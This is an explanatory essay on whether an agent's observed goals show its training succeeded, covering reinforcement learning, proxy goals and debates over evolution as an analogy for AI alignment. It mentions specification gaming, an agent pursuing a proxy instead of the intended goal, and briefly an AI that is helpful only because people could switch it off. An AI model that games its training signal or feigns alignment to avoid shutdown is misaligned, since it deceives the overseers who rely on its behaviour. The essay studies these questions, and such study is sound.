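# When an agent's observed goals count as evidence that its training process succeeded

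## What does it mean to say that training succeeded?

In machine learning, training means repeatedly adjusting a program's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the program scores better on some measure. Many trained programs are agents, meaning that they take in a situation, act, and by acting change the situation they face next. People describe such agents by their goals, such as winning at chess or getting out of a maze. They describe animals and one another in the same way, although no engineer built either. In all these cases, people who see an agent steadily pursue a goal may conclude that the process that produced it works well. Whether that follows depends on what "works well" means, and it can mean several different things.

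An optimizer, in a broad sense that covers both machines and organisms, is a process that changes agents by keeping what scores well. It needs no intentions or foresight. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the word more strictly, for a system that searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Natural selection hardly fits that definition, since nothing in nature stores a formula for fitness, though the paper also treats evolution as an optimizer by analogy.

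Darwin illustrated natural selection with wolves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* recounts. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and are less likely to starve, so they leave more cubs, which tend to have long legs too. After enough generations, long legs are common. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Philosophers have since found unusual populations that meet these conditions without evolving, and others that evolve without meeting them, but the conditions fit ordinary cases. The score in natural selection is reproductive success or, more exactly, inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts the gene copies that relatives pass on.

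Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, and the parameters, θ, fix the policy. One of the oldest methods, REINFORCE, runs the agent through an episode, such as one game, and then applies an update which, without a factor that discounts later rewards, looks like this:

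θ(new) = θ + η · Σₖ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

Here sₖ and aₖ are the situation and the action at step k, and π(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. Gₖ is the total reward from that step onward. The term ∇ log π is the direction to nudge the parameters to make the action more probable, and η sets the size of the nudge. A large positive total makes the action much more probable next time, and a negative total makes it less probable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sums up the effect as reinforcing good behaviour and reducing the chance of bad, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes policy-gradient updates, the family that includes REINFORCE, in much the same way. Engineers often flip the sign and call this gradient descent, following the slope of an error downward instead of the slope of the reward upward. The formula has no term for what the designer intended.

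The resemblance between the two processes is more than a figure of speech. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an identity that biologists use to account for change in a population:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

In this equation, θ is the trait and w is relative fitness. The covariance term is the change that comes from some variants multiplying faster than others, and the remaining term is the change within the variants themselves. Frank derives from this equation a general form of update that includes natural selection and stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random samples of data) as special cases. Frank presents the result as mathematical structure, not as an empirical hypothesis. Grimmer (2026) goes further in *Direct From Darwin*, proving that stochastic gradient descent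 faithfully simulates evolution in an asexual population when noise of a particular form is added to represent genetic drift. Adam, a widely used optimizer, needs a small modification before this result applies to it.

That justifies using one word for both processes, but it leaves open what the score measures in a given case and whether anybody chose it. Because of the covariance term, a trait's average also rises when the trait merely correlates with fitness without contributing to it, which is why the philosopher Elliott Sober separates selection *for* a trait from selection *of* it.

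### The pupil and the Friday test

Suppose a teacher wants a pupil to understand fractions. Understanding is hard to observe directly, so the teacher sets a test every Friday, and the pupil's parents pay a coin for each mark. The questions nearly always come from one workbook.

The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to pursue, in this case understanding. The training signal is the score that the optimizer acts on, here the marks and the coins that follow them. Designers choose a signal because they cannot put an intention directly into a formula, and they can choose badly. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces as well as for winning, and so may find ways to capture pieces even if it loses the game. Natural selection also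 has a training signal, but it has no designer and so no intended goal in the literal sense.

A proxy is something that correlated with the intended goal or the training signal during training but can stop correlating with it later. For the pupil, recalling workbook answers is a proxy. It correlates with high marks, and to some degree with understanding, until somebody sets a question from another book. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, but they lead to different behavior once the doors are blue and other objects are red.

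An agent's observed goal is the one that best predicts what it does across the situations where someone has watched it. For this pupil, it may be none of the things above. If she works hard for the teacher who praises her, leaves the page blank when a substitute will mark it, and forgets to collect her coins, then the goal that best predicts her behavior is winning that teacher's approval.

Prediction matters here because a goal that merely lists what the agent did explains nothing. Hubinger and colleagues define a closely related concept, the behavioural objective, as the objective that one would recover by reasoning backwards perfectly from behaviour. They point out that even a bottle cap has one in a trivial sense, because it perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Attributing a goal to an agent is useful when an observer can use it to predict what the agent will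 do in a case the observer has not yet seen.

Machine learning researchers have their own terms for most of this. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three levels of specification, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug without breaking anything.

| Term | The pupil | Rudner and Toner | Hubinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Understanding fractions | Ideal specification | The programmers' intended goal |
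| Training signal | Marks on the Friday test | Design specification | Base objective |
| Observed goal | The teacher's approval | Revealed specification (the behaviour itself) | Behavioural objective |

Rudner and Toner reserve the word "proxy" for the design specification, because whatever a designer writes down only stands in for what the designer wants. This is compatible with the definition above. The Friday mark, for example, is both the training signal and a proxy for understanding.

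Schools can reward something other than what they want from students. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, describes universities that want students to learn but reward grades, and attributes files of old examinations, essay-writing services and plagiarism to this. Rewarding a measure can also make it less reliable. The New Republic's *Settling Scores* quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell, who held that achievement tests may be good indicators under ordinary teaching but lose that value once scores become the aim of the teaching. A proxy that was sound when the teacher picked it may therefore become unreliable.

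The pupil knows about the coins and can plan to get them. A program may not represent its reward at all, and REINFORCE will still make rewarded actions more probable. Hubinger and colleagues observe that once training is over, the agent's actions no longer depend on the training signal. They depend on whatever training left inside the agent, which may be a goal of getting reward or red things, or a set of habits that no single goal describes well. The textbook chapter's statement that the agent always learns to maximize its reward is a natural way to set up the problem, but it may not describe the trained agent.

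The phrase "training succeeded" is ambiguous. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a student who copies homework answers to get a good mark. If a machine does the equivalent, a researcher testing learning algorithms can count it as a success because the algorithm found a way to achieve the stated objective, but someone who wanted the work done properly has to count it as a failure.

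### From a goal to a verdict on the process

The inference that people draw from an agent's goals runs as follows:

1. The agent robustly pursues X. Across many situations, some of them unlike training, X predicts what the agent does.
2. X is there because the process favoured X.
3. So the process is good at instilling goals that are chosen.

If a pupil was given coins for good marks and now chases marks in every subject and at every school she attends, few people would conclude that her parents and teachers know how to give children whatever aims they like. The same reasoning is harder to resist when the agent is impressive and its goal sounds like one that somebody might have wanted it to have.

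Robust pursuit does not by itself establish step 2. Kerr grants that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about their work without any formal reward, and calls the rewarder in such cases "only a fortunate bystander". Similarly, if a pupil loved fractions before receiving any coins, the coins did not cause that love. It is also not enough for the process to have favoured something near X and produced X as a by-product.

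The move to step 3 is larger and changes two things. First, it goes from a goal that the process *favoured* to goals that somebody *chose*, and these differ whenever the training signal captures the intention badly. For example, the coins favoured marks although the teacher wanted understanding. Second, it goes from one goal to goals in general. Even if the teacher had wanted marks all along, a single success with marks would be weak evidence about what happens when she wants patience or honesty.

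People stop at different points along this road, and they end up holding at least three different claims:

- The possibility claim: an optimizer can produce an agent that pursues X.
- The targeting claim: an optimizer, or those who direct it, can reliably produce whichever goal was chosen beforehand.
- The durability claim: a goal, once produced, survives a large change of environment.

One debate over human ambition contains all three claims. Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, argued that natural selection had done shockingly well at making people pursue status, and took this as good news about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. After criticism, Tyre restated the point as a possibility claim, that in at least some circumstances evolution can give an organism an abstract concept as a long-term aim, and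 added that this does not show alignment is easy. One commenter said the case proved that such goals can survive a massive shift between training and later life, which is a durability claim. Another wanted the goals to match something that can be specified without observing what people pursue, as the targeting claim requires.

A variation on the pupil example shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose thirty children go through the coin scheme and one comes to care about understanding fractions, while the rest care about coins. Her family then moves, the new school has no tests, and within a month she has lost interest. The possibility claim is true, because the scheme produced the goal once. The targeting claim is false, because the scheme produced the goal in only one child out of thirty, and the durability claim is false because the goal didn't last.

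A goal can also be durable without meeting the other conditions. Suppose a boy wants to outdo his older sister, and the wish lasts through school, university and his first job. Suppose also that he brought the wish from home and that no system of coin rewards could have created it. His goal is stable, but it is no evidence that the school can instil that goal, let alone one the teacher chose.

A school can have targeting without durability. At a third school, the head names a habit each September, such as neat handwriting, speed, or checking every answer twice, and by December nearly all the children pursue it. In July the payments stop and the children drop the habit. Targeting differs from possibility only for goals outside the school's range, since a school that can instil whichever goal it picks can instil each of them. If no payment produces curiosity, the head still controls habits,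 but the possibility claim about curiosity is false. A targeting claim therefore needs a stated range of goals, which people who make one often leave out.

### What a builder needs

Someone who builds an agent starts with a goal and has to get the agent to pursue it. Only the targeting claim addresses whether they can do this. The possibility claim is still useful, because one real case refutes an argument that no agent can come to pursue X. But a builder who knows only that some agent came to pursue X does not know whether the next attempt will produce an agent that pursues X or something else.

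A stable goal helps only if it is the right one, because steady and skillful pursuit of a wrong goal makes things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts how the world will change and one that estimates how good each outcome is. If the estimates of goodness are systematically wrong, better predictions make the agent more competent at reaching the wrong outcomes. An observer who recorded only that the agent pursues some goal steadily, and does so well in new surroundings, would count this as progress.

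A builder who had only the possibility claim could still train many agents, find out what each one pursues, and discard all but the right ones. The builder and the optimizer together would then reliably produce agents with the chosen goals, provided that the right goal turns up often enough and the check is good. The method depends mostly on the check, because a poor one would let through agents with the wrong goals, just as a teacher who used Friday marks to pick out the children who really understand would include many who had memorized the workbook.

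## Did evolution fail to make people pursue reproductive fitness?

People who expect trained AI systems to end up with the wrong goals often cite humans as a precedent. Natural selection selected human ancestors for reproductive success for millions of years, yet many people today choose to have few children or none. On this account, an optimizer can run for a very long time without its training signal becoming the goal of the agents it produces. Several writers think the account is false, or true but useless for predicting AI. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what counts as evolution's target.

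### What inclusive genetic fitness measures

The simplest measure of fitness is the number of offspring an individual contributes to the next generation. If a moth has 300 young and 1% of them survive to breed, its fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. If a gene variant for darker wings raises survival to 1.33%, its carriers have a fitness of about 4. Starting from ten moths of each kind, the darker kind makes up 4⁷ / (3⁷ + 4⁷), or about 88%, of the population after seven generations. That share depends on the ratio of the two fitness values, not their absolute size, so moths with a fitness of 4 would become less common in a population that averaged 5.

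A gene can also spread by causing its carrier to help relatives, who probably carry it too. Inclusive genetic fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, therefore adds the extra offspring that an individual enables relatives to have, weighted by relatedness. The weight for a full sister is one half, so a woman who gives up one child of her own so that her sister can raise three more increases her inclusive fitness, because 3 × ½ is more than 1. The one half is the chance that a sister carries the same variant where members of the species differ, not the share of all genes that sisters have in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that even a chimpanzee shares about 95% of a person's genes.

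### The argument from contraception

The argument predates the debate about AI. In a passage that Econlib (2010) quotes, Robert Wright's *The Moral Animal* explains why a species shaped by natural selection would use birth control. In Wright's view, people evolved to love sex and to love the children it produced, so they didn't need an overwhelming conscious desire for children in order to reproduce. That changed only when contraceptives let people have sex without pregnancy.

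Yudkowsky applied the same psychology to designed minds. His essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Their reason, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that selection cannot adjust one organism's behaviour to suit its situation. Selection works only by some ancestors leaving more descendants than others. Ancestors who liked sugar ate more fruit and had more children, until everyone liked sugar. In a rich modern country, the same taste leads people to eat chocolate, gain weight and possibly have fewer children, but their taste buds don't change in response. Yudkowsky argues that a person who aimed to maximize copies of their genes would never eat a cookie unless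 starving.

*Thou Art Godshatter* gives a historical explanation for why selection did not produce people who want fitness itself. Yudkowsky grants that such an agent is possible in principle. It would eat without feeling hungry, because it would know that starving organisms leave no descendants. But long before any animal could reason about reproduction, brains learned from reward, and selection favoured rewards that were closely tied to behaviour and only distantly tied to fitness. An animal that could not work out that fat eaten in autumn would help it breed in spring could still learn that fatty food tastes good. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. Replacing all of these with one abstract aim would have required a redesign, and selection works by small changes. Yudkowsky calls the outcome "godshatter", because a single criterion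 splintered into many desires, such as those for sex, sweetness, music and the company of one's children, which people pursue whether or not they lead to reproduction.

Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument about computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to infer that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Simply disliking pain takes much less computation. The genome would also have had to carry a ready-made model of DNA, because nothing early humans saw or heard would have let them discover it. But the genome can encode ideas of food and pain briefly, because they connect directly to the senses. Hubinger and colleagues put limited weight on the human case. In a footnote, they call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

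Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on the evolution analogy in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which again uses ice cream and contraception as examples of preferences that evolution did not select for. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book concludes that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

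These writers draw conclusions of very different strength. The weaker conclusion is that an optimizer's training signal *need not* become its product's goal. A single real case is enough to establish this. The stronger conclusion is that a trained agent will *by default* come to behave in ways that have almost nothing to do with what its training favoured. One species cannot establish that unless whatever happened to humans would also happen to a trained network.

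### Fitness as a measurement

The writer Kaj Sotala rejects the premise that selection was ever "for" fitness, using the example of an imaginary breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, of which 36 carry two copies of a pale variant, 48 carry one copy and 16 carry none. The breeder keeps all the moths with two copies, three quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. If each remaining moth passes on 100 gene copies, the pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark variant from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses, in new copies per original copy, are therefore 45 and 32.5, and the pale variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The breeder was selecting for paleness and may not know what fitness is. The two fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder favoured one variant over the other, and they would be the same if birds had removed the same moths.

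On this view, selection has no constant target. English peppered moths were mostly pale, became mostly dark when soot blackened the trees, and became pale again when the air cleared. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A bush that evolves a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trees replace bushes. Once every plant is a tree, they shade one another, use energy to grow trunks, and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

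Sotala judges evolution's success by whether people still have the drives that selection favoured, such as wanting sex, caring for children and feeling jealous, and he thinks they mostly do. He also does not accept that contraception broke a previously reliable link between these drives and reproduction. Some foraging peoples have long limited their families by infanticide or neglect, and family size has always varied with how much children require and contribute. In one 2022 survey, 78% of respondents had children or wanted them. Sotala infers that an AI trained steadily on one criterion might keep to it better than humans do, because selection pushed humans towards many things at once.

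His critics answer that selection does not pick moth colours arbitrarily. A breeder's preference for paleness causes pale moths to reproduce more, whereas in the wild soot and birds determine which moths survive, and the population's colour follows from that. Pale moths and dark moths each spread during the period when they left more surviving young, so reproduction explains both changes, while a preference for colour would need a new explanation each time. The trees fit this pattern too, because each tree out-reproduced the bushes beside it even while the average fell.

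The survival of old drives is also consistent with the contraception argument, which assumes that the drives stay the same while their consequences change. Sperm donation may be the clearest case of changed consequences. A few serial donors have each fathered hundreds of children with little effort, but nearly all other men ignore the opportunity, including those who understand the biology. Infanticide is also a weak precedent for contraception, because it follows a pregnancy that endangers the mother and uses a great deal of her energy.

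In later discussion, Sotala accepted the modest conclusion and disputed only the ambitious one. The remaining disagreement is about how much human behaviour has changed. His critics point out that an abstract drive doesn't specify particular actions, so it can lead to unprecedented ones when circumstances change. For example, curiosity and fear of death led people to eradicate smallpox. Sotala replies that someone from ancient times would have understood the motive immediately, and that people would probably be happy with an AI whose values extended to new situations this recognizably. That seems right if the AI's original drives were good. But his critics are considering an AI that wanted something odd all along and was helpful only because people could switch it off.

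### Counting people instead

Jacob Cannell accepts that evolution has a target and claims that humans hit it. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) responds to the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an agent's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Cannell measures evolution's success by the number of copies of the genes that define a species. By this measure, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He considers the growth of human intelligence to be such a leap in abilities, and it produced an enormous number of humans. He regards whether individuals consciously aim to reproduce as a design detail, and argues that critics who focus on it are ignoring the score.

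Cannell also says that ruins of intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that died out soon after building cities would have counted against his view. Archaeologists might have found such ruins if intelligence tended to stop species from reproducing, but they have found none. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Cannell acknowledges, people could not be here to ask the question if their own species had died out like this. The missing ruins could also mean only that no other species became intelligent enough to build cities.

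The commenter TekhneMakre replied that selection promotes genes that increase their *share* of the gene pool, whatever happens to the pool's size. Suppose, for example, that a fraction p of a species carries gene A, that non-carriers leave 1.10 − 0.20p offspring each, and that carriers always leave 5% more than that. When A is rare, the population grows by about 10% a generation. Because carriers always leave more offspring, A spreads until everyone has it. Each individual then leaves 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945 offspring, so the species shrinks by 5.5% a generation and heads towards extinction because of a gene that selection promoted. A gene with the opposite effects, which gave its carriers slightly fewer offspring than non-carriers but raised everyone's numbers as it spread, would disappear.

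Another reader of the essay objected that this makes success meaningless, because a gene that took over a population while cutting it from a million to ten would get a perfect score. Cannell's answer to TekhneMakre is that selection among groups and species works against such genes. His critics accept that groups compete but argue that selection acts almost entirely through competition between variants within a gene pool. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* suggests that relative fitness may be the target specifically in sexual species, where the calculation counts a gene's share of the species' descendants and leaves out the growth of the whole species. TekhneMakre instead distinguishes between species that have room to expand, where selecting for share and selecting for numbers are nearly the same, and species that have filled their habitat, where one variant can gain only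 at the expense of another.

Population is also an odd measure of evolutionary success. Another commenter proposed total body mass as a rough measure. The commenter noted that cattle then score higher than humans because humans breed them for food, yet few people would conclude that cattle have especially well-designed motives.

Even if Cannell's score is the right one, it measures results rather than goals. Few people want to maximize the number of humans, and those who helped the population grow, for example by improving farming or medicine, mostly had other aims. Similarly, a pupil who cares only about her teacher's approval can still get full marks. Cannell's figures are evidence against the idea that agents with goals of their own must drive the score to zero, but they are not evidence that people pursue fitness.

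### Was it the same kind of training?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope describes human values and inclusive genetic fitness as almost totally misaligned, a claim Sotala and Cannell dispute. But he argues that AI developers can learn nothing from this misalignment.

His reason is that evolution involves two kinds of learning at very different speeds. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation. In that time, selection changes the mix of genes in the population once. Death erases what each brain learned, except for what culture passes on. Selection therefore shaped brains only indirectly, through their architecture and built-in rewards, and a person's goals came from learning during life. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the network directly. A few have experimented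 with an outer process that searches over inner learning processes, but Pope doubts anyone would give the inner process a billion times more computation than the outer one.

Pope concludes that modern people are new systems that grew up with different inputs, rather than ancestral people placed in new surroundings. A child in a modern city likes ice cream because they have tried it and found it rewarding. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose vehicles explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers have nothing to learn from its safety record, since they can just avoid using landmines.

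One answer is that the genome passed from the old environment to the new one. Selection shaped the genome, including its instructions for building a reward system, and the genome has changed little since people lived by foraging. If the genome is the trained object, then the savannah was its training environment and the city is a new one. This keeps the comparison with AI training but weakens it, because a genome is not an agent and no AI developer trains anything much like one. The mathematical resemblance between selection and gradient descent does not remove this difficulty, because selection changes genomes while gradient descent changes finished networks.

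Pope's objection doesn't refute the modest conclusion, since any optimizer can provide a counterexample to a claim about all optimizers. But Pope seems to be right that evolution is very weak evidence of how *often* gradient descent will produce the wrong goal.

### No goals, and a designer who has one

Evolution intends nothing, so people can't have failed to do what it intended. Gradient descent intends nothing either, so in machine learning the only intentions are the engineers'. The human case can therefore bear on whether a training signal becomes an agent's goal, but not on whether designers choose signals that capture what they want, because nobody chose reproductive fitness as a signal.

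A related but stronger objection is that no genome could guarantee that every adult, whatever their upbringing, wants something as abstract as the spread of their genes. If the task was impossible, evolution's failure is little evidence about whether people who can adjust a network directly will succeed. Hubinger and colleagues' point about DNA supports this objection, since they also treat the genome as a bottleneck that ordinary machine learning lacks.

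The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes avoids both objections by replacing evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. Ev designs humans a hundred thousand years ago, and she does intend them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as pain so that they avoid injury and a reward for sweetness so that they eat sugary food when hungry. She tests her design on the savannah, corrects some faults, and leaves it to run. Ev corresponds to AI programmers, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to the training of an AI, and an adult corresponds to the finished system. Pope himself regards lifetime learning as the more informative comparison.

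Byrnes then lists things that would have surprised Ev. People care intensely about horoscopes and particular tattoos. Some dislike the drives she gave them and take drugs to change their appetite or attention. Her reward for exploring the local area now leads people to stay indoors and play video games. Even a careful designer could be surprised in these ways. Ev chose the drives and the learning algorithm in full detail, but she could not foresee what people would want once they could invent new technology.

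The story has a weakness of its own, because Byrnes invented Ev's intention. Its facts come from the same human history as before, and the moral would change if he had given her another aim, such as filling the planet with people. Ev also never returns to check on her work, whereas AI developers can test a system in new conditions and retrain it. Byrnes himself considers evolution too unlike AI development to be of much use as an example, except against someone who believes that reinforcement learning can never produce an agent with the wrong goal.

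### Three targets and three verdicts

| Target | How people do | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive genetic fitness | Few pursue it, and most pass up easy ways to raise it | The theory of selection, which applies equally to moths |
| The drives that selection favoured in ancestors | Most people still act on them | Either ancestral conditions or a look at living people |
| Population size | Very high score, though few people aim at it | A count, which Cannell proposed when humans were already numerous |

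Fitness has the best claim to be independent of what people turned out to want, because biologists define it from changes in gene frequency and use the same definition for bacteria. It is still less precise than it sounds. Byrnes notes that history so far fits selection for DNA molecules, for DNA simulated on a computer, and for anything that does the same job as DNA. These targets would differ in practice only if people someday replaced their DNA or uploaded their minds, in which case evolution would have succeeded by one definition and failed completely by another. The ambiguity doesn't affect the answer for people today, because a man who never considers donating sperm neglects all of these targets equally.

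Population size is also independent of people's desires, but it is not independent of the outcome. Cannell's critics accuse him of picking an extreme result and then claiming it was the target of the search all along. A target named after the result is known needs more support than one named beforehand.

Whether a list of ancestral drives is independent of people's observed behavior depends on how a researcher arrives at it. Someone who knew only that calories were scarce on the savannah, and that sweet foods supplied them, could predict a taste for sugar without meeting anyone who had it, and that prediction could have been wrong. Sotala's list also includes the desire to make art, and it is much harder to see how anyone would have predicted that without first noticing that people make art. If the list comes from watching people, they are bound to match it, and the match is no evidence that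 selection is good at producing particular drives. The desire for status, which some writers count as a success for evolution, needs to be checked for the same problem.

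## Does the desire for status show that evolution can instil a goal?

A person's status is, roughly, how much the people around them admire or defer to them. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre starts from the fact that the markers of status vary greatly, and include money, technical skill, military success and a scientist's citation count. People still learn which markers count where they live, and many plan around them, sometimes for decades and in careers that did not exist when humans were foragers. Tyre also cites Robin Hanson, who attributes a large share of human activity to seeking status or associating with people who have it.

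Tyre saw no counterpart to contraception in the case of status, which people in industrial cities still recognize and work for. Tyre suggested two reasons why selection might have favoured a concept of status over a concept of fitness. A concept of status may have done more to help ancestors reproduce, or it may have been easier to build into a brain. A footnote raised the doubt, which later commenters took up, that "status" may be only a name for whichever parts of ancestral status-seeking happened to carry over into other cultures.

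### A pattern nobody chose

The main reply came from a commenter who denied that evolution had "tried" to make people want status. The commenter called status at most a proxy for fitness, and guessed that it is now a poor one, much less closely tied to reproduction than the importance people give it would suggest. More generally, the commenter argued that if a system reflects on itself and has been under pressure to want coherent things, anyone who examines it afterwards will find some patterns in its goals, and that the hard part of aligning an AI is choosing those patterns. A language model might have a robust goal related to predicting text, but this would give people no reason to expect it to treat them well.

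Another commenter gave the example of an agent that happens to start wanting paperclips. Each training step may make it better at getting them, but the training is a success only if somebody had picked paperclips as the goal.

Tyre accepted the point, writing that if people try to align an AI with one thing and it ends up robustly pursuing a proxy, "we definitely didn't succeed". In reply to someone else, Tyre agreed that evolution had failed at its own "alignment goal", and had failed just as badly even if the desire for status carried over well to new conditions. But Tyre was still surprised that evolution got as far as it did. A genome can't list the markers of status, because they differ from place to place, yet it somehow builds a brain that learns the local markers and plans around them. Tyre had expected a jumble of narrow drives, and continued to count the case as some evidence about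 whether goals carry over.

That claim about durability has its own problems. When a commenter asked how Tyre could tell a goal that had survived the arrival of technological civilization from one that civilization had distorted or added to, Tyre admitted to judging by eye. Another commenter suggested that people had designed their culture around status. Schools, platoons and companies put people into groups where they compare themselves with one another, and ceremonies and titles draw attention to rank. Since culture changes faster than genes, the drive for status may fit modern life well because institutions were built to suit it. If so, modern life was an easier test than it looks, because people who already wanted status built much of it. Similarly, confectioners built an industry around the taste for sugar, but its sales are not evidence that the taste still serves its old function.

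One commenter also observed that Tyre counts the matches when judging status but the mismatches when judging fitness. People who say evolution failed on fitness point to the mismatches and pass over the many adults who plan their lives around raising children. For status, Tyre pointed to the matches and passed over people who put enormous effort into levelling up a video-game character or following Taylor Swift, with little benefit to themselves. Matches are easy to find when the concept is vague. If a man spends the evening with friends, he can be read as improving his standing among them, and if he works late instead, he can be read as seeking a promotion. A defender of the concept answered that it still predicts that people will tend to do one of the few things that raise their status rather than one of the many that don't. That is a real prediction, but a loose one for a claim about what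 people maximize.

### What the restatement keeps

Tyre later called the original post badly written and restated its argument more narrowly, as an objection to one explanation of godshatter, Yudkowsky's word for people's splintered desires. According to that explanation, selection can attach desires only to things close to the senses, so it could not have made people want fitness itself. Tyre offers status as a counterexample, because it is abstract and people pursue it anyway.

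The evidence comes from comparing the desire for status with male sexual preferences. Heterosexual men tend to be attracted to certain bodily features that went along with fertility and health in the past. Learning that a particular woman is infertile does not make her less attractive to them, which suggests that they desire the features themselves. Tyre cannot write a similar list of features for status. People work hard for a reputation on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face, so they can't just want a fixed set of looks or gestures.

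If this is right, it supports the claim that such a goal can be instilled, and it removes one argument for pessimism. A later reviewer of the post similarly called it a small piece of evidence against one of many reasons to expect disaster. The reviewer added that the point would have been extremely valuable twenty years earlier, but it now seems obvious that developers can produce AI systems that pursue abstract aims.

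The reviewer's own objection is that people's genes first led them to seek certain things, and people then formed a concept of "human status" to describe what they were seeking. With slightly different genes, they would have sought something slightly different and called that status. Grooming is a marker of status in some primates, but the reviewer did not start looking for chances to be groomed after learning this. On reflection, the reviewer thinks the concept and the genes evolved together. This doesn't threaten the possibility claim, since an agent can pursue something abstract no matter when people named it. But it does mean that the close match between what people want and what they call status provides very little evidence about how accurate evolution was.

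### Four properties of a goal

Another commenter thought Tyre had mixed up four properties. Suppose a surgeon turns down a well-paid job because she believes her colleagues would think less of her for taking it. Nothing she sees or tastes rewards her for refusing. She acts on her internal picture of the world, and the commenter calls this *model-based motivation*. If she also works for ten years towards a professorship, she shows *explicit long-term planning*.

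*Unified purpose* requires more, because what she does at the hospital, at home and in her choir would all have to serve one end, so that she would accept a little embarrassment in the choir for a larger gain at work. A *precisely targeted goal* would have to match something an observer can specify without first watching what people pursue. Inclusive genetic fitness can be specified this way because it comes from theory.

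The commenter thinks model-based motivation and long-term planning are common. People show both when they pursue status, but they also show both when they plan for years around having children, so status is not special in this respect. The commenter thinks unified purpose and precise targeting are rare, and does not find them in most status-seeking. Most people have a collection of motives that are all somewhat related to status, though a small minority, perhaps sociopaths, may pursue it as a single purpose. The commenter also had not seen anyone define status well enough to check whether people aim at exactly that.

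This removes much of the apparent conflict between Tyre and Yudkowsky. The godshatter essay is mainly about purpose and precision, while Tyre's examples are mainly about planning and the use of an internal model. The two are compatible because a person can plan skilfully for decades in pursuit of just one of the many desires that evolution produced instead of a single desire for reproductive fitness.

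When people asked why status deserved more attention than curiosity or romantic love, Tyre argued that curious people do whatever interests them and need no concept of curiosity to do so. Some people, by contrast, habitually make plans that look like attempts to maximize status. Not everyone does this. One commenter reported having chased status for half a lifetime before deciding it was a waste of time, and knew others who had never seen the point.

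### Approval without a concept of status

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who invented the designer Ev, disagrees that natural selection gave people a concept of status. In his example, a boy called Bob wants to sit at the cool kids' table at lunch, and at dinner dreams of being a movie star. An observer can describe both desires as status-seeking, but Bob may never have connected them, and there need not be a single idea, verbal or otherwise, that is active in his brain on both occasions. Byrnes compares Bob to a caveman called Oog, who sometimes wants meat and sometimes vegetables. Oog's culture thinks of eating meat and eating vegetables as unrelated activities, as English speakers think of eating and dancing. Oog can plan competently to get both foods without having a concept of eating.

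Tyre replied that people from very different starting points pursue whatever is prestigious locally. He thought this looked like evidence of an implicit concept of status connected to the brain's planning, although he accepted a patchwork of narrow adaptations as the default hypothesis. Byrnes needs another explanation for why so many different people converge on local prestige, and he gives one in *Social drives 2*.

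Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of innate rewards, including a negative one for pain and a positive one for eating when hungry. He proposes that people also have an innate "Approval Reward". A person's Approval Reward is positive when someone else seems to feel good while thinking about or dealing with that person, and negative when they seem to feel bad. Its strength depends on whether the brain has classed the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on how much the encounter matters, which the brain tracks through bodily arousal. The approval of friends and idols therefore counts most. Byrnes uses this to explain why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

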